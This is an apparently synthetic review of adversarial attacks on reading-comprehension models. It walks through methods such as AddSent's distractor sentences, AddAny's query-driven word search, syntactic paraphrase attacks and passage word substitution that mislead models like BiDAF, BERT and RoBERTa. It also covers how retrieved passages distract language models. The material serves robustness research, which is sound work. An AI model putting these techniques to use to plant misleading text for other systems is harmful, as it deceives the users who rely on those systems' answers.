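# Adversarial attacks on reading-comprehension systems through syntax and word choice, and whether added linguistic features make models more vulnerable

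## Extractive question answering and the linguistic features added to it

Extractive question answering means answering a question by selecting a span, an unbroken run of words, from a given passage. Researchers often call it machine reading comprehension. By the end of 2018, neural networks had matched human scores on its best-known test. But such systems can pick a wrong answer when someone adds a sentence that copies the question's grammar and vocabulary without answering it.

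Some systems receive linguistic features along with the words, such as parts of speech, parse trees or dictionary relations like synonymy, all computed by outside tools. Researchers have argued both that these features might strengthen the resemblance an attacker imitates and that they might help a model tell a real answer from a lookalike.

### The task and its scores

Most of the experiments use SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it from 536 Wikipedia articles. They paid crowdworkers to write questions about single paragraphs and highlight the answers, which gave 107,785 question-answer pairs. They asked the workers to use their own words and disabled copying and pasting. Even so, a question often shares names and numbers with the sentence that answers it.

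One paragraph in the article on Super Bowl 50 discusses quarterbacks' ages. Peyton Manning, at 39, was the oldest quarterback to play in a Super Bowl. The previous record holder was John Elway, who was 38 when he "led the Broncos to victory in Super Bowl XXXIII". The question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?" and the correct span is "John Elway". A system has to find the right sentence and then the boundaries of the answer, in a paragraph that also mentions another quarterback and another age.

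Two scores measure success. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of predictions identical to a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. In the compact form found in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), with *P* as the bag of predicted words and *G* as the bag of reference words,

$$F1 = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

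Suppose the reference answer is "monsoon trough" and the system returns "movement of the monsoon trough". If we leave out "the", the prediction has four words, the reference has two, and they share two. F1 is 2 × 2 / (4 + 2), or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the best match counts. Rajpurkar and colleagues took this pair of phrases from disagreements between human annotators, who scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. The annotators disagreed mostly because they drew the boundaries of answers differently.

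F1 can also give partial credit to wrong answers. If the correct answer is "Super Bowl XXXIII", answering "Super Bowl XXXIV" earns 0.67, although it names the wrong game. A fall in F1 under attack can therefore understate how many answers have become wrong.

### How a model finds the span

The first model for SQuAD was a logistic regression over some 180 million features, most of them built from words and parse-tree paths. It reached an F1 of 51.0%. Neural networks soon overtook it. One of them, BiDAF, introduced in *Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension* (Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues, 2016), became a standard target for attacks.

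BiDAF first turns each word in the passage and the question into a vector, a list of numbers. Part of the vector comes from a pretrained table that gives similar vectors to words used in similar ways, and part comes from the word's spelling. A recurrent network then processes the passage and the question separately, running over each in both directions and adjusting each word's vector to reflect the words around it. As a result, "Bowl" after "Super" has a different vector from "bowl" in a recipe.

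The attention layer brings the two together. For every passage word *t*, with vector $h_t$, and every question word *j*, with vector $u_j$, the model computes a similarity

$$S_{tj} = w^\top [h_t;\, u_j;\, h_t \circ u_j]$$

where *w* is a list of learned weights, the semicolons join vectors end to end and ∘ multiplies them element by element. These similarities serve two purposes. Each passage word receives a weighted average of the question words most similar to it. In the opposite direction, the model takes each passage word's highest similarity to any question word and turns these maxima into weights over the passage. One close match is enough to give a passage word a large weight, though its vector does carry some of the surrounding sentence.

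Another recurrent network processes the combined vectors, and the output layer assigns each position a probability of starting the answer and a probability of ending it. The model returns the span whose start and end probabilities have the largest product. Removing the passage-to-question attention lowered F1 on the development set from 77.3 to 67.7.

Training only raises the probability of the correct start and end positions and does not test whether the chosen sentence answers the question. A model can therefore lower its training error either by understanding the passage or by learning a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what makes it correct.

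Pretrained transformers replaced this design. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, first trained a network to predict hidden words in about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. For SQuAD, they joined the question and passage into one sequence in which every word can attend to every other, and added only two new vectors, one for the start of the answer and one for the end. A single BERT model reached a test F1 of 91.8, compared with 85.8 for a BiDAF with pretrained contextual vectors and 91.2 for people.

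Most question answering now uses generative language models, which write answers instead of selecting them. Extraction is still used where the wording must come verbatim from the source. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, found that a 150-million-parameter extractor beat the best large language model they tried, with a word-level F1 of 53.6 against 48.7. Their benchmark has only 100 query-text pairs, and the small model was trained on labels that a large one had generated.

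### The linguistic features

In this literature, a linguistic feature is an explicit input that an outside tool or resource supplies. The table below shows roughly how standard tools would label "Elway led the Broncos to victory", a sentence shortened from the SQuAD paragraph. The last column is based on the question about the 38-year-old quarterback.

| Word | Part of speech | Entity type | Dependency relation | Exact match |
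|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elway | proper noun | person | subject of "led" | no |
| led | past-tense verb | none | root of the sentence | no |
| the | determiner | none | determiner of "Broncos" | yes |
| Broncos | plural proper noun | organisation | object of "led" | no |
| to | preposition | none | marks the role of "victory" | no |
| victory | common noun | none | modifier of "led" | no |

Part-of-speech tags and entity types narrow down what can answer a question, since "who" calls for a person and "when" for a date. The dependency tree links each word to its head, the word it depends on, and labels the link. It records who did what to whom, even when the words are far apart. *Structural Embedding of Syntactic Trees for Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2017) gives an example sentence in which some thirty words separate the subject, "The Annual Conference", from the phrase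 "basic unit of organization", but a single link joins them in the dependency tree.

A constituency tree shows how words group into phrases. In bracket form, the example is [sentence [noun phrase Elway] [verb phrase led [noun phrase the Broncos] [prepositional phrase to [noun phrase victory]]]]. Since most answers are complete phrases, the brackets mark likely places for an answer to begin and end.

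WordNet is a lexical database of English that groups words into sets sharing one sense and links the sets by relations of meaning. "Victory" shares a set with "triumph" and has "defeat" as its antonym. Both reading-comprehension models and attackers can use this database. *Explicit Utilization of General Knowledge in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Wang and Jiang, 2018) gives the example of a SQuAD question that asks about a "borough" when the passage mentions only "Brooklyn". WordNet can connect the two words because it lists Brooklyn as a kind of borough.

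The exact-match flag, the simplest of these inputs, is on when a passage word also occurs in the question. In the short example it is on only for "the". In the full sentence it is also on for "Super", "Bowl", "XXXIII" and "38", but off for "John Elway". These matches are near the answer, but the same words in any other sentence would also turn the flag on.

### Three ways into the model

A feature-augmented model receives linguistic features in addition to the words themselves, and it can use them at different points. The simplest method is to append them to the word vector. In *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions*, Chen, Fisch and colleagues (2017) appended a part-of-speech tag, an entity tag, the word's frequency and three exact-match flags to each passage word's vector. They also appended an "aligned question embedding", an average of the question words' vectors weighted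 by their similarity to the passage word.

They then removed inputs from the full model, which had an F1 of 78.8. Removing the tags and word frequency lowered F1 to 78.0. The flags and the aligned embedding both signal overlap with the question. Removing either one lowered F1 by 1.5 points, but removing both lowered it to 59.4. The model therefore needed at least one of these overlap signals, while the grammatical information helped only slightly.

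How much these features help depends on the model. In *End-to-End Answer Chunk Extraction and Ranking for Reading Comprehension*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) used an earlier, weaker network. Removing part-of-speech tags lowered its F1 from 71.2 to 68.8, a slightly larger drop than removing the word-match flag caused. In *The Death of Feature Engineering?*, Li and Zhang (2024) joined part-of-speech, entity and dependency labels to BERT's output and tested on SQuAD 2.0, which adds over 50,000 unanswerable questions. The labels raised the smaller BERT's F1 by 2.14 points but did not improve the larger one's (81.34 without them, 81.20 with them), perhaps because it had already learned most of what they contain during pretraining.

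A feature can also guide attention. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *SG-Net*, added a layer to BERT in which each word attends only to itself and its ancestors in the dependency tree, meaning its head, its head's head and so on up to the root. In the example, "the" would attend to itself, "Broncos" and "led", but not to "Elway" or "victory". The model averages the layer's output with BERT's ordinary output, so links outside the tree still influence the result. F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 86.8 to 87.9. Wang and Jiang guide attention with WordNet links instead of parse links.

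Researchers continue to add syntactic information to language models, although standard transformers contain no parse trees. *GiLT* (2026) describes a language model that adjusts its attention scores by, among other things, the distance between words in a dependency graph. Li (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Linguistic Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models*, multiplied attention scores by a measure of syntactic similarity between two sentences. This raised accuracy by 3.85 points on average in recognising paraphrases across languages, among pairs that share many words but may differ in meaning. Although this task is not question answering, models can be misled in both by word overlap without shared meaning.

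The last option is to let a feature constrain the output. For their logistic regression, Rajpurkar and colleagues considered only phrases from the constituency tree as candidate answers. Only 77.3% of the correct answers in the development set were such phrases, so the constraint capped the model's accuracy. Yu and colleagues tried a looser filter, which kept any span whose sequence of part-of-speech tags had occurred among the training answers. It retained the correct answer for more than 90% of questions but lowered their network's F1 by 0.4 points. Filters like these discard ill-formed spans but can still let through a wrong name that is well formed.

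### Adversaries and robustness

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) measures how easily a model goes wrong by using an adversary, defined as a function *A* that takes a passage, question and answer (*p*, *q*, *a*), and optionally the model *f*, and returns an altered example (*p′*, *q′*, *a′*). A human must still judge *a′* to be the correct answer to the new question and passage, and the new example must stay close to the original. Without the first requirement, a prediction marked wrong might not be the model's error, because the adversary could have changed the facts that made the answer correct.

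Standard accuracy is the average score over a test set *D*, with *v* as the F1 between the model's answer and the correct one:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big((p,q,a),\,f\big)$$

Adversarial accuracy applies the adversary to every example first:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(f) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,q,a)\in D} v\big(A(p,q,a,f),\,f\big)$$

If a model answers "John Elway" on the original paragraph and names someone else after the alteration, the question adds 1 to the first sum and 0 to the second. Comparisons between models need both numbers, since a weak model may lose few points only because its original score was low. Adversarial accuracy also applies only to the adversary used in the test. A model that stays accurate under a fixed attack may still fail under an adaptive attack, which is designed to target that model or its defence.

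For a feature-augmented model, *f* includes the tagger or parser as well as the network. The tagger or parser runs again on the altered text, so an attacker who alters the passage also partly controls the features.

Models can fail such tests in opposite ways. Jia and Liang contrast two sentences, "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". A model that treats them as equivalent is overstable, because it does not respond to a small change that alters the meaning. An oversensitive model changes its answer when only the wording has changed. Image classifiers are known to be oversensitive, since their output can change after a disturbance too faint for people to see. Correcting oversensitivity could make overstability worse, because training a model to ignore differences in wording may also teach it to ignore differences that matter.

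Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they require. Some need none and rely only on the expectation that models are overstable. A black-box attacker can submit passages and see the model's answers. AddSent, the standard black-box attack, uses this access to try several distractor sentences and keep the most harmful one.

With probability access, the attacker also sees the probability the model assigns to each possible answer. This makes a step-by-step search much easier, because the probabilities shift a little with each edit and the attacker can tell from them whether the search is working. The F1 of the top answer is less useful for this, since it stays the same through many small edits and then drops abruptly. An attacker with gradient access also knows the model's internal weights and can calculate how a change to each word vector would affect the error. A model that survives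 a black-box attack may therefore still fail against one that uses gradients. If a model fails even when the attacker has no access to it, anyone who can edit the passage can exploit it.

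## Experiments that insert a misleading sentence

Jia and Liang attacked SQuAD models by adding text to the end of the paragraph while leaving the question and the correct answer unchanged. They added text instead of editing the paragraph because most edits to a sentence change its meaning and could change the correct answer. Added text avoids this problem as long as it does not contradict that answer. They put the text at the end because a sentence in the middle could separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to.

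### The four steps of AddSent

Jia and Liang's main attack, AddSent, turns the question into a distractor sentence that resembles the question but neither answers it nor contradicts the true answer. They illustrate it with the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

The first step changes the question's meaning. A program replaces nouns and adjectives with their antonyms in WordNet, so "domestic" becomes "foreign". It replaces names and numbers with the nearest word in GloVe, a pretrained table of word vectors, so "ABC" becomes "NBC", another American television network. To help keep the result grammatical, the program takes the nearest word with the same part-of-speech tag, and ignores the tag only if none of the 100 nearest words match. The question now reads "What NBC division handles foreign television distribution?" If the program finds nothing to change,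 the model gets the original paragraph.

The second step is to choose a fake answer of the same type as the correct one. Jia and Liang defined 26 types, mostly from the part-of-speech and entity tags of Stanford's CoreNLP toolkit, and assigned one fake answer to each by hand. The fake answer for a person is "Jeff Dean". In the example, CoreNLP recognised no named entity in the correct answer but tagged it as a proper noun, so the fake answer is the one for proper nouns, "Central Park".

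The third step combines the altered question and the fake answer into a statement. A parser divides the question into phrases, and one of about 50 handwritten rules rearranges them. The rule for this example applies to any question that consists of "what" or "which", a noun phrase and a verb phrase. It uses the template "The [noun phrase] of [answer] [verb phrase]" to produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Four of the six words after "what" in the original question reappear in this sentence in the same order.

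The parser and the rules make mistakes, so in the fourth step people repair the sentence. Five crowdworkers each edit it independently, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or incompatible with the correct answer. AddSent then tries each remaining version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. If *S* is the set of approved sentences and *p* + *s* is the paragraph with sentence *s* at the end, the attack selects

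$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s \in S} v\big((p+s,\,q,\,a),\,f\big)$$

where *v* is again the F1 of the model's answer. If the crowdworkers approve no sentence, the paragraph stays as it was.

AddSent uses lexical knowledge to choose the substitutes and syntactic knowledge to preserve the question's form. WordNet, taggers and parsers also supply inputs to feature-augmented models. The fake answer has the same type as the correct one, so a model that checks only an answer's type cannot reject it. But a model could in principle reject the sentence by using WordNet's record that "foreign" is the opposite of "domestic".

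For the SQuAD question about the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the misleading sentence was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A BiDAF ensemble, which combines several trained copies of the model, answered "John Elway" before this sentence was added and "Jeff Dean" afterward. The sentence has a different number and event from the question, and it does not mention anyone's age.

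### Attacks with less or more access

AddSent requires the model's answers, though at most five for each question. AddOneSent instead adds one approved sentence chosen at random, so the attacker needs no access to the model or its training data.

AddAny requires much more access and ignores grammar. It adds ten words, which it first picks at random from the 1,000 most frequent words in a corpus of English. It then goes through the ten positions in random order. At each position it tries 20 random common words and every word in the question, and keeps the word that gives the lowest expected F1:

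$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{F1}] = \sum_{\hat a} P_f(\hat a \mid p+s,\,q)\;\mathrm{F1}(\hat a, a)$$

The expected F1 is the average F1 score of all the answers the model could return, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and a completely wrong answer 0.4, the expected F1 is 0.6. If a new word shifts the probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45, the expected F1 falls to 0.55, although the model still returns the correct answer.

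The search stops when the model's top answer has an F1 of 0. If three passes over the ten positions don't achieve this, AddAny starts four more random sequences and searches all five in parallel for up to three more passes. A ten-word question gives about 30 candidates for each position, or 300 queries per pass over each sequence, so a full search can take more than 5,000 queries. The resulting text is gibberish that contains many of the question's words.

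AddCommon runs the same search using only common words, so comparing it with AddAny shows how much repeating words from the question strengthens the attack.

### Results for models and people

Jia and Liang tested the attacks on 1,000 random examples from SQuAD's development set. While designing the attacks, they used BiDAF and Match-LSTM, another recurrent network, each as a single model and as an ensemble. The table gives the average F1 of these four systems.

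| Attack | Added text | Access needed | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 75.7 |
| AddOneSent | a random approved sentence | none | 43.4 |
| AddSent | the most harmful of up to five approved sentences | answers | 31.3 |
| AddCommon | ten common words found by search | answer probabilities | 46.1 |
| AddAny | ten words, including question words, found by search | answer probabilities | 6.7 |

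AddAny differs from AddCommon only in that its search can also use the question's words, which lowers F1 by a further 39 points. Much of AddAny's effect therefore comes from word overlap with the question. But AddCommon still lowers F1 by almost 30 points, so the models could also go wrong when the added words were not deliberately taken from the question.

Jia and Liang also ran AddSent on twelve other published models that they had not used during development, to check whether the weakness was limited to two architectures. Across all sixteen models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4, and every model lost at least 27 points. AddOneSent, which does not query the model, lowered the average to 46.6, most of the drop that AddSent caused.

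These drops in score would mean little if the sentences also misled people, so Jia and Liang gave each original and altered paragraph to three crowdworkers and took the majority answer. Human F1 was 92.6 on the original paragraphs, 79.5 with AddSent and 89.2 with AddOneSent.

The AddSent figure exaggerates the effect on people because it counts the worst result from up to five versions of a paragraph, and people sometimes make mistakes on any text. People who miss one question in twenty would make at least one mistake in five independent attempts about 23% of the time, even if the paragraph never changed. AddOneSent uses a single version, so it gives a fairer comparison. It lowered people's scores by 3.4 points and the sixteen models' scores by 28.8.

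Jia and Liang also read 100 of the AddSent sentences that misled the BiDAF ensemble. Only one could count as an answer to the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven had minor grammatical errors, such as "The Alaskan Archipelago are made up almost entirely of hamsters." AddAny needs too many queries to test on people, but Jia and Liang read 100 of its word sequences and found none that contradicted the correct answer.

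### Where the errors occurred

To isolate the effect of AddSent, Jia and Liang looked at questions that the four main systems had answered exactly right before the attack. When a system then went wrong, it took its new answer from the added sentence 96.6% of the time. People who went wrong did so only 27.3% of the time, which suggests that most human errors were unrelated to the attack.

The BiDAF models sometimes returned very long answers. For the single model, 5.0% of the wrong answers were longer than any correct answer in the development set. BiDAF predicts the start and end of an answer independently, so it can place the end in the added sentence and the start in the original text.

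Of 100 sentences that misled the BiDAF ensemble, 75 contained a changed name, 33 an antonym and 17 a changed number or date, with some containing more than one change. The model was therefore often misled by a sentence about the wrong person, place or organisation. For example, when the sentence "Tanzania is curbing corruption" was added, the model answered "How does Kenya curb corruption?" with "corruption". These counts do not show which kind of change works best, because Jia and Liang did not report how often each occurred in sentences that failed to mislead.

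The attack succeeded less often on short questions. Among the questions that the BiDAF ensemble still answered correctly, 32.7% had eight words or fewer, compared with 11.8% of those the attack caused it to get wrong. AddSent always changes at least one word of the question. A single change may remove most of the resemblance between a short question and the misleading sentence, but it leaves many matching words when the question is long.

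The models also did better when the original paragraph repeated part of the question exactly. The question shared a run of four words with the original paragraph in 41.5% of the ensemble's successes and 21.0% of its failures. Some of the successes may therefore have the same cause as the failures, which is that the model picks the closest match to the question. In those successes, the closest match happened to be the sentence with the real answer.

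AddSent exploits a weakness that different models largely share. Sentences selected to mislead the single Match-LSTM model lowered the single BiDAF model's F1 to 40.3, compared with 45.7 for randomly chosen sentences and 34.3 for sentences selected against BiDAF itself. AddAny's word sequences are much more specific to the model they were found for. Those found for Match-LSTM left BiDAF with an F1 of 57.1, while those found for BiDAF left it with only 4.8. A researcher testing a new model with AddAny must therefore run the search again, because old word sequences would make the model look more robust than it is.

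### Pretrained models and multiple-choice questions

All sixteen models in this experiment predate BERT. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2021) objected that many later papers cited the results as if they described current systems. The ReasoNet ensemble, which had the highest ordinary score of the sixteen, reached an F1 of 39 under AddSent. In later tests that Bowman cites, AddSent still lowered F1 from 87 to 64 for the smaller version of BERT and from 89 to 69 for XLNet, another pretrained transformer. Researchers continue to use the AddSent data, as in *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026).

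*The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (Miller, Krauth and colleagues, 2020) makes a larger comparison, covering more than 100 models submitted to the SQuAD leaderboard. Each extra point of ordinary F1 was associated with about 1.5 extra points under AddSent. But ordinary scores explained only 73% of the variation in AddSent scores, compared with 89% to 99% of the variation in scores on new test questions about unaltered text from four sources. Two models with the same ordinary score can therefore differ noticeably under AddSent, and their use of linguistic features is one of many possible reasons.

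In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2020) adapted AddSent to RACE, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to create a benchmark called AdvRACE. Their program replaces nouns and numbers with nearby words in GloVe, and at most one other word with its WordNet antonym. If this changes nothing, as happened with 28.9% of the questions, the program inserts "not".

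The program then completes the altered question with one of the wrong options. People wrote these options to look plausible, so they usually mislead models better than a stock phrase like "Central Park". The program inserts the resulting sentence at a random point in the passage and adds a second one with different substitutions and another wrong option. In one passage, the correct answer is that Everett was trying to persuade Mr. Hanson to provide money for a skateboard park. One of the added sentences is "Larkin was trying to dissuade Mr. Lyons to beautify the neighbourhood."

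The larger version of BERT fell from 68.5% to 25.5% accuracy, which is no better than guessing among four options. RoBERTa, a BERT model with longer pretraining on more data, fell from 83.7% to 62.3%. ALBERT, the strongest of the four models tested, fell from 86.0% to 69.2%. Professional annotators answered 89.8% of a sample of 50 altered questions correctly, and Si and colleagues attributed their errors to ordinary misreading.

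Another AdvRACE test leaves the passage unchanged and replaces the wrong options with phrases copied from it. This lowered ALBERT's accuracy to 52.0%, a larger drop than the added sentences caused, although annotators still answered 95.9% correctly. The correct options in RACE are usually paraphrases, so a model that relies on matching words will tend to choose a copied phrase.

Si and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on passages with added sentences. Its accuracy on the AddSent version of RACE rose from 62.3% to 88.0%, higher than its 82.1% on the original questions. To find out why, they made a new test in which the added text combined the unaltered question with the correct answer. This should make the task trivial, and RoBERTa without the added training scored 95.8%. The model with that training scored 19.7%, below chance. It had apparently learned to reject whatever answer the added sentence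 contained, even when it was correct. Jia and Liang had likewise found that retraining BiDAF gave little protection once they changed the fake answers and the position of the added sentence.

### Models trained with unanswerable questions

Training on SQuAD 2.0 might give models a more general defence. The dataset's unanswerable questions closely resemble the passage but have no answer there, so a model has to detect small differences in meaning. In *The Impacts of Unanswerable Questions on the Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension*, Tran, Do and colleagues (2023) trained BERT, RoBERTa and SpanBERT (a version of BERT whose pretraining hides whole runs of words) on either the original SQuAD or SQuAD 2.0. They then attacked the models with sentences similar to AddOneSent's.

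The extra training did not reduce RoBERTa's loss of F1 on answerable questions, which was 21.0 points with the original training data and 26.8 with SQuAD 2.0. However, the models trained on SQuAD 2.0 could also reply that a question had no answer, and they often did so under attack. RoBERTa switched from a correct answer to "unanswerable" on 20.5% of the questions.

Tran and colleagues next removed this option and took the best remaining answer. The table shows F1 on answerable questions before and after the attack.

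| Model | Original SQuAD training | SQuAD 2.0 training, forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 88.4 → 63.8 | 88.5 → 69.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.5 → 70.5 | 91.4 → 75.1 |
| SpanBERT | 91.5 → 68.6 | 91.3 → 75.8 |

The models trained on SQuAD 2.0 scored almost the same as the other models before the attack, but between 4.6 and 7.2 points higher after it. They also had a higher average F1 under attack on five other question-answering datasets, at 42.3 compared with 39.3. The training had therefore helped them handle lookalike sentences. But a real system can force an answer only if the passage is already known to contain one, and that is often what the user needs to find out.

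The attack sentences were also of lower quality than those in the original experiment, because a program wrote them and crowdworkers did not correct them. Tran and colleagues judged 31 out of 100 to be meaningless. In one, the program mistook the noun "kind" in "What kind of company" for an adjective and changed it to "unkind". Meaningless sentences still do not answer the question, but with them the test may partly measure how a model handles nonsense.

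A simpler attack showed what the models had probably learned instead. It turns the question into a statement with a wrong answer and puts "not" before the first adjective. For a question about which choice is typically left independent, where the correct answer is "encoding", the attack adds "base64 choice is typically left not independent". Because so few words change, the added sentence resembles the question even more closely than most AddSent sentences do.

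The F1 of models trained on SQuAD 2.0 fell by 57 to 61 points when they were allowed to output "unanswerable". For 38% to 45% of the questions, their output changed from a correct answer to "unanswerable". Tran and colleagues suggest that these models find the sentence with the greatest word overlap and use that sentence alone to classify the question as answerable or not. If so, the models had learned to detect the "not" but did not search the rest of the paragraph for the answer.

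### How often misleading text occurs

Experiments that add a lookalike sentence provide good evidence that models rely on resemblance, since the original paragraph and the question stay the same and people can still find the answer. They don't measure how often such sentences occur in ordinary text. If one passage in a hundred contained a sentence as harmful as AddSent's, a 39-point drop on that passage would lower the average F1 by only 0.39 points. However, an attacker who can edit the passages can choose how many of them contain such a sentence.

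Models can also score much lower on ordinary text, without any attack. Miller and colleagues wrote new SQuAD-style questions for New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. The models' average F1 fell by 3.8, 14.0 and 17.4 points respectively, while human F1 fell by no more than 3.0. They also measured how far the syntax of each question differed from that of the sentence containing its answer, but differences between the datasets on this measure explained only a small part of the drops. Syntactic resemblance matters a great deal when someone deliberately copies the question, but it does not seem to be the main reason models score lower on unfamiliar text.

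Text that resembles the question without answering it is probably more common in systems that search a document collection and pass the results to a language model, because search tends to return passages that resemble the question. In *The Distracting Effect*, Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) instructed language models to decline to answer if a passage did not contain the answer. They scored each irrelevant passage by the probability that the model would answer anyway. Irrelevant passages near the top of the search results had higher scores. When a second model re-sorted the results to improve them, the irrelevant passages it ranked highest had even higher scores.

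When Amiraz and colleagues placed a highly distracting passage beside one with the correct answer, accuracy fell by about 6 to 11 points, depending on the language model. The drop may differ in everyday use, because they used standard benchmark questions and a language model wrote some of the distracting passages. The result suggests that better search alone will not remove the problem.

The harm also depends on whether the correct information is present. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, gave six open-weight language models true statements about the wrong person, year or place, which closely resemble AddSent's distractors. On multiple-choice questions that the models could answer without any context, such a statement alone led them to the corresponding wrong answer in 29.3% of cases. When the correct fact was also stated, the rate was 0.9%.

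AddSent always leaves the correct answer in the paragraph, so the second figure is the closer comparison. The task was easier than SQuAD, though, because each statement was a single claim and the models could already answer the questions correctly. Even when the correct fact was present, a false statement about the right subject misled the models in 21.0% of cases. AddSent's crowdworkers would have rejected such a statement for contradicting the correct answer.

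## Experiments that rewrite the question or the passage

AddSent leaves the question and the original passage unchanged, but other attacks rewrite one of them. These attacks test for oversensitivity when the rewrite keeps the meaning, and therefore the answer, and for overstability when it changes the question's meaning.

Tests that rephrase a question and tests that change its meaning cannot replace each other. A model that ignored the question would pass every test of the first kind and fail every test of the second.

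### Rewrites that keep the meaning

The most direct way to test the effect of grammar is to change a sentence's structure and keep its content. In *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018) trained a network to do this. They took more than 50 million English sentences, each paired with an English machine translation of its Czech counterpart, and parsed both sentences in each pair. The network learned to produce a paraphrase from the original sentence and the paraphrase's parse tree.

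Users only have to choose a template, which contains the top two levels of the tree, and another network fills in the rest. One template consists of a prepositional phrase, a comma, a noun phrase and a verb phrase. It turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", a line from a film review, into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A classifier that had correctly rated the original as negative rated the new version as positive.

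Iyyer and colleagues tested sentiment classification and entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), not question answering. They tried ten templates on each sentence and counted the attack as successful if at least one paraphrase turned a correct prediction into a wrong one. It succeeded on 41.8% of the sentiment examples and 33.8% of the entailment examples. Ordinary back-translation, which mostly replaces words and keeps the grammar, succeeded on about 20% in both tasks.

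New sentence structures therefore misled these classifiers more often than new words did. But the classifiers were recurrent networks that only had to choose a label, so the experiment does not show how often a new structure would prevent a model from finding an answer in a passage.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, did test question answering, using BiDAF on SQuAD. Their method paraphrases a question by translating it into Portuguese and French and back. It scores each paraphrase *x′* of a question *x* by

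$$S(x, x') = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(x' \mid x)}{P(x \mid x)}\right)$$

where *P*(*x′* | *x*) is the probability that the translation models turn *x* into *x′*. Some questions have many good paraphrases, which then share the probability between them. Dividing by the probability of getting the original question back makes the scores comparable across questions. The method tries paraphrases with high enough scores until the model's answer changes.

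It then turns successful paraphrases into general rules. If changing "What color is it?" to "Which color is it?" alters the answer, one possible rule replaces "What color" with "Which color". A broader rule uses a part-of-speech tag to replace "What" with "Which" before any noun. The method discards rules that often change the meaning and selects a small set that affects many questions. The table shows some of the rules for BiDAF and the share of its correct answers that each rule made wrong.

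| Rule | Rewritten question | Change in answer | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| "?" becomes "??" | How long is the Rhine?? | "1,230 km" → "more than 1,050,000" | 3% |
| "What is" becomes "What's" | What's the NASUWT? | "Trade unions" → "Teachers in Wales" | 2% |
| "What did" becomes "And what did" | And what did Tesla develop in 1887? | "an induction motor" → "laboratory" | 2% |
| "What" becomes "Which" before a noun | Which resource was mined in the Newcastle area? | "coal" → "wool" | 1% |

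Each rule affects few questions, but anyone can apply it without testing the model on each question first. The percentages leave out wrong answers that became right, so the net loss in accuracy may be smaller.

Word substitution usually targets the passage. Li, Ni and colleagues (2024), in *Deceiving Question-Answering Models*, introduced QA-Attack, which normally targets five words. It chooses them by adding two scores. One is the attention each word receives in a question-answering version of T5, a pretrained transformer that writes its answers. The other measures how much the log-probability of the answer *a* falls when the attack deletes word $c_i$ from passage *C*:

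$$I_i = \log P(a \mid q, C) - \log P(a \mid q, C \setminus c_i)$$

BERT then generates two replacements for each word, and the attack selects a version of the passage that changes the answer. Li and colleagues reported that this lowered T5's F1 on SQuAD from 88.9 to 4.67.

That figure is hard to trust because the exact-match score under the same attack is 5.68, which is higher than F1. Under SQuAD's definitions, exact match can't exceed F1, because every exact match has an F1 of 1.

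Results also differ for TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms. Li and colleagues found that it left BERT with an F1 of 23.0. *TASA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2022) had earlier reported that it lowered the F1 of a BERT model of the same size from 88.2 to 78.2. A loss of about ten points is probably a better guide to the effect of synonym substitution alone.

QA-Attack's replacements are also not always synonyms, since BERT predicts words that fit a gap, whether or not they mean the same as the original. In one example, the question is "Who ruled the Duchy of Normandy?" The attack changes "Richard I of Normandy" in the passage to "William I of Normandy", and the model answers with the new name. The altered passage supports this answer, so the model did not make a mistake. Li and colleagues checked meaning only with automatic measures, such as word overlap with the original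 passage, and changing one name in a long passage barely affects these.

### Questions that the passage no longer answers

Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, looked for overstability, which they call undersensitivity. They changed questions so that the passage no longer answered them and checked whether the model still gave its original answer $\hat{y}$. An attack succeeded only if the model gave that answer a higher probability than before:

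$$P(\hat{y} \mid p, q') > P(\hat{y} \mid p, q)$$

This condition is strict because a model that uses the whole question should become less confident when the question no longer matches the passage.

In one passage, Spanish forces capture Fort Caroline and rename it San Mateo. The question is "What was Fort Caroline renamed to after the Spanish attack?" BERT answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 98%. When the adversarial attack replaced "Fort Caroline" with "Robert Oppenheimer", the probability of "San Mateo" rose to 99%.

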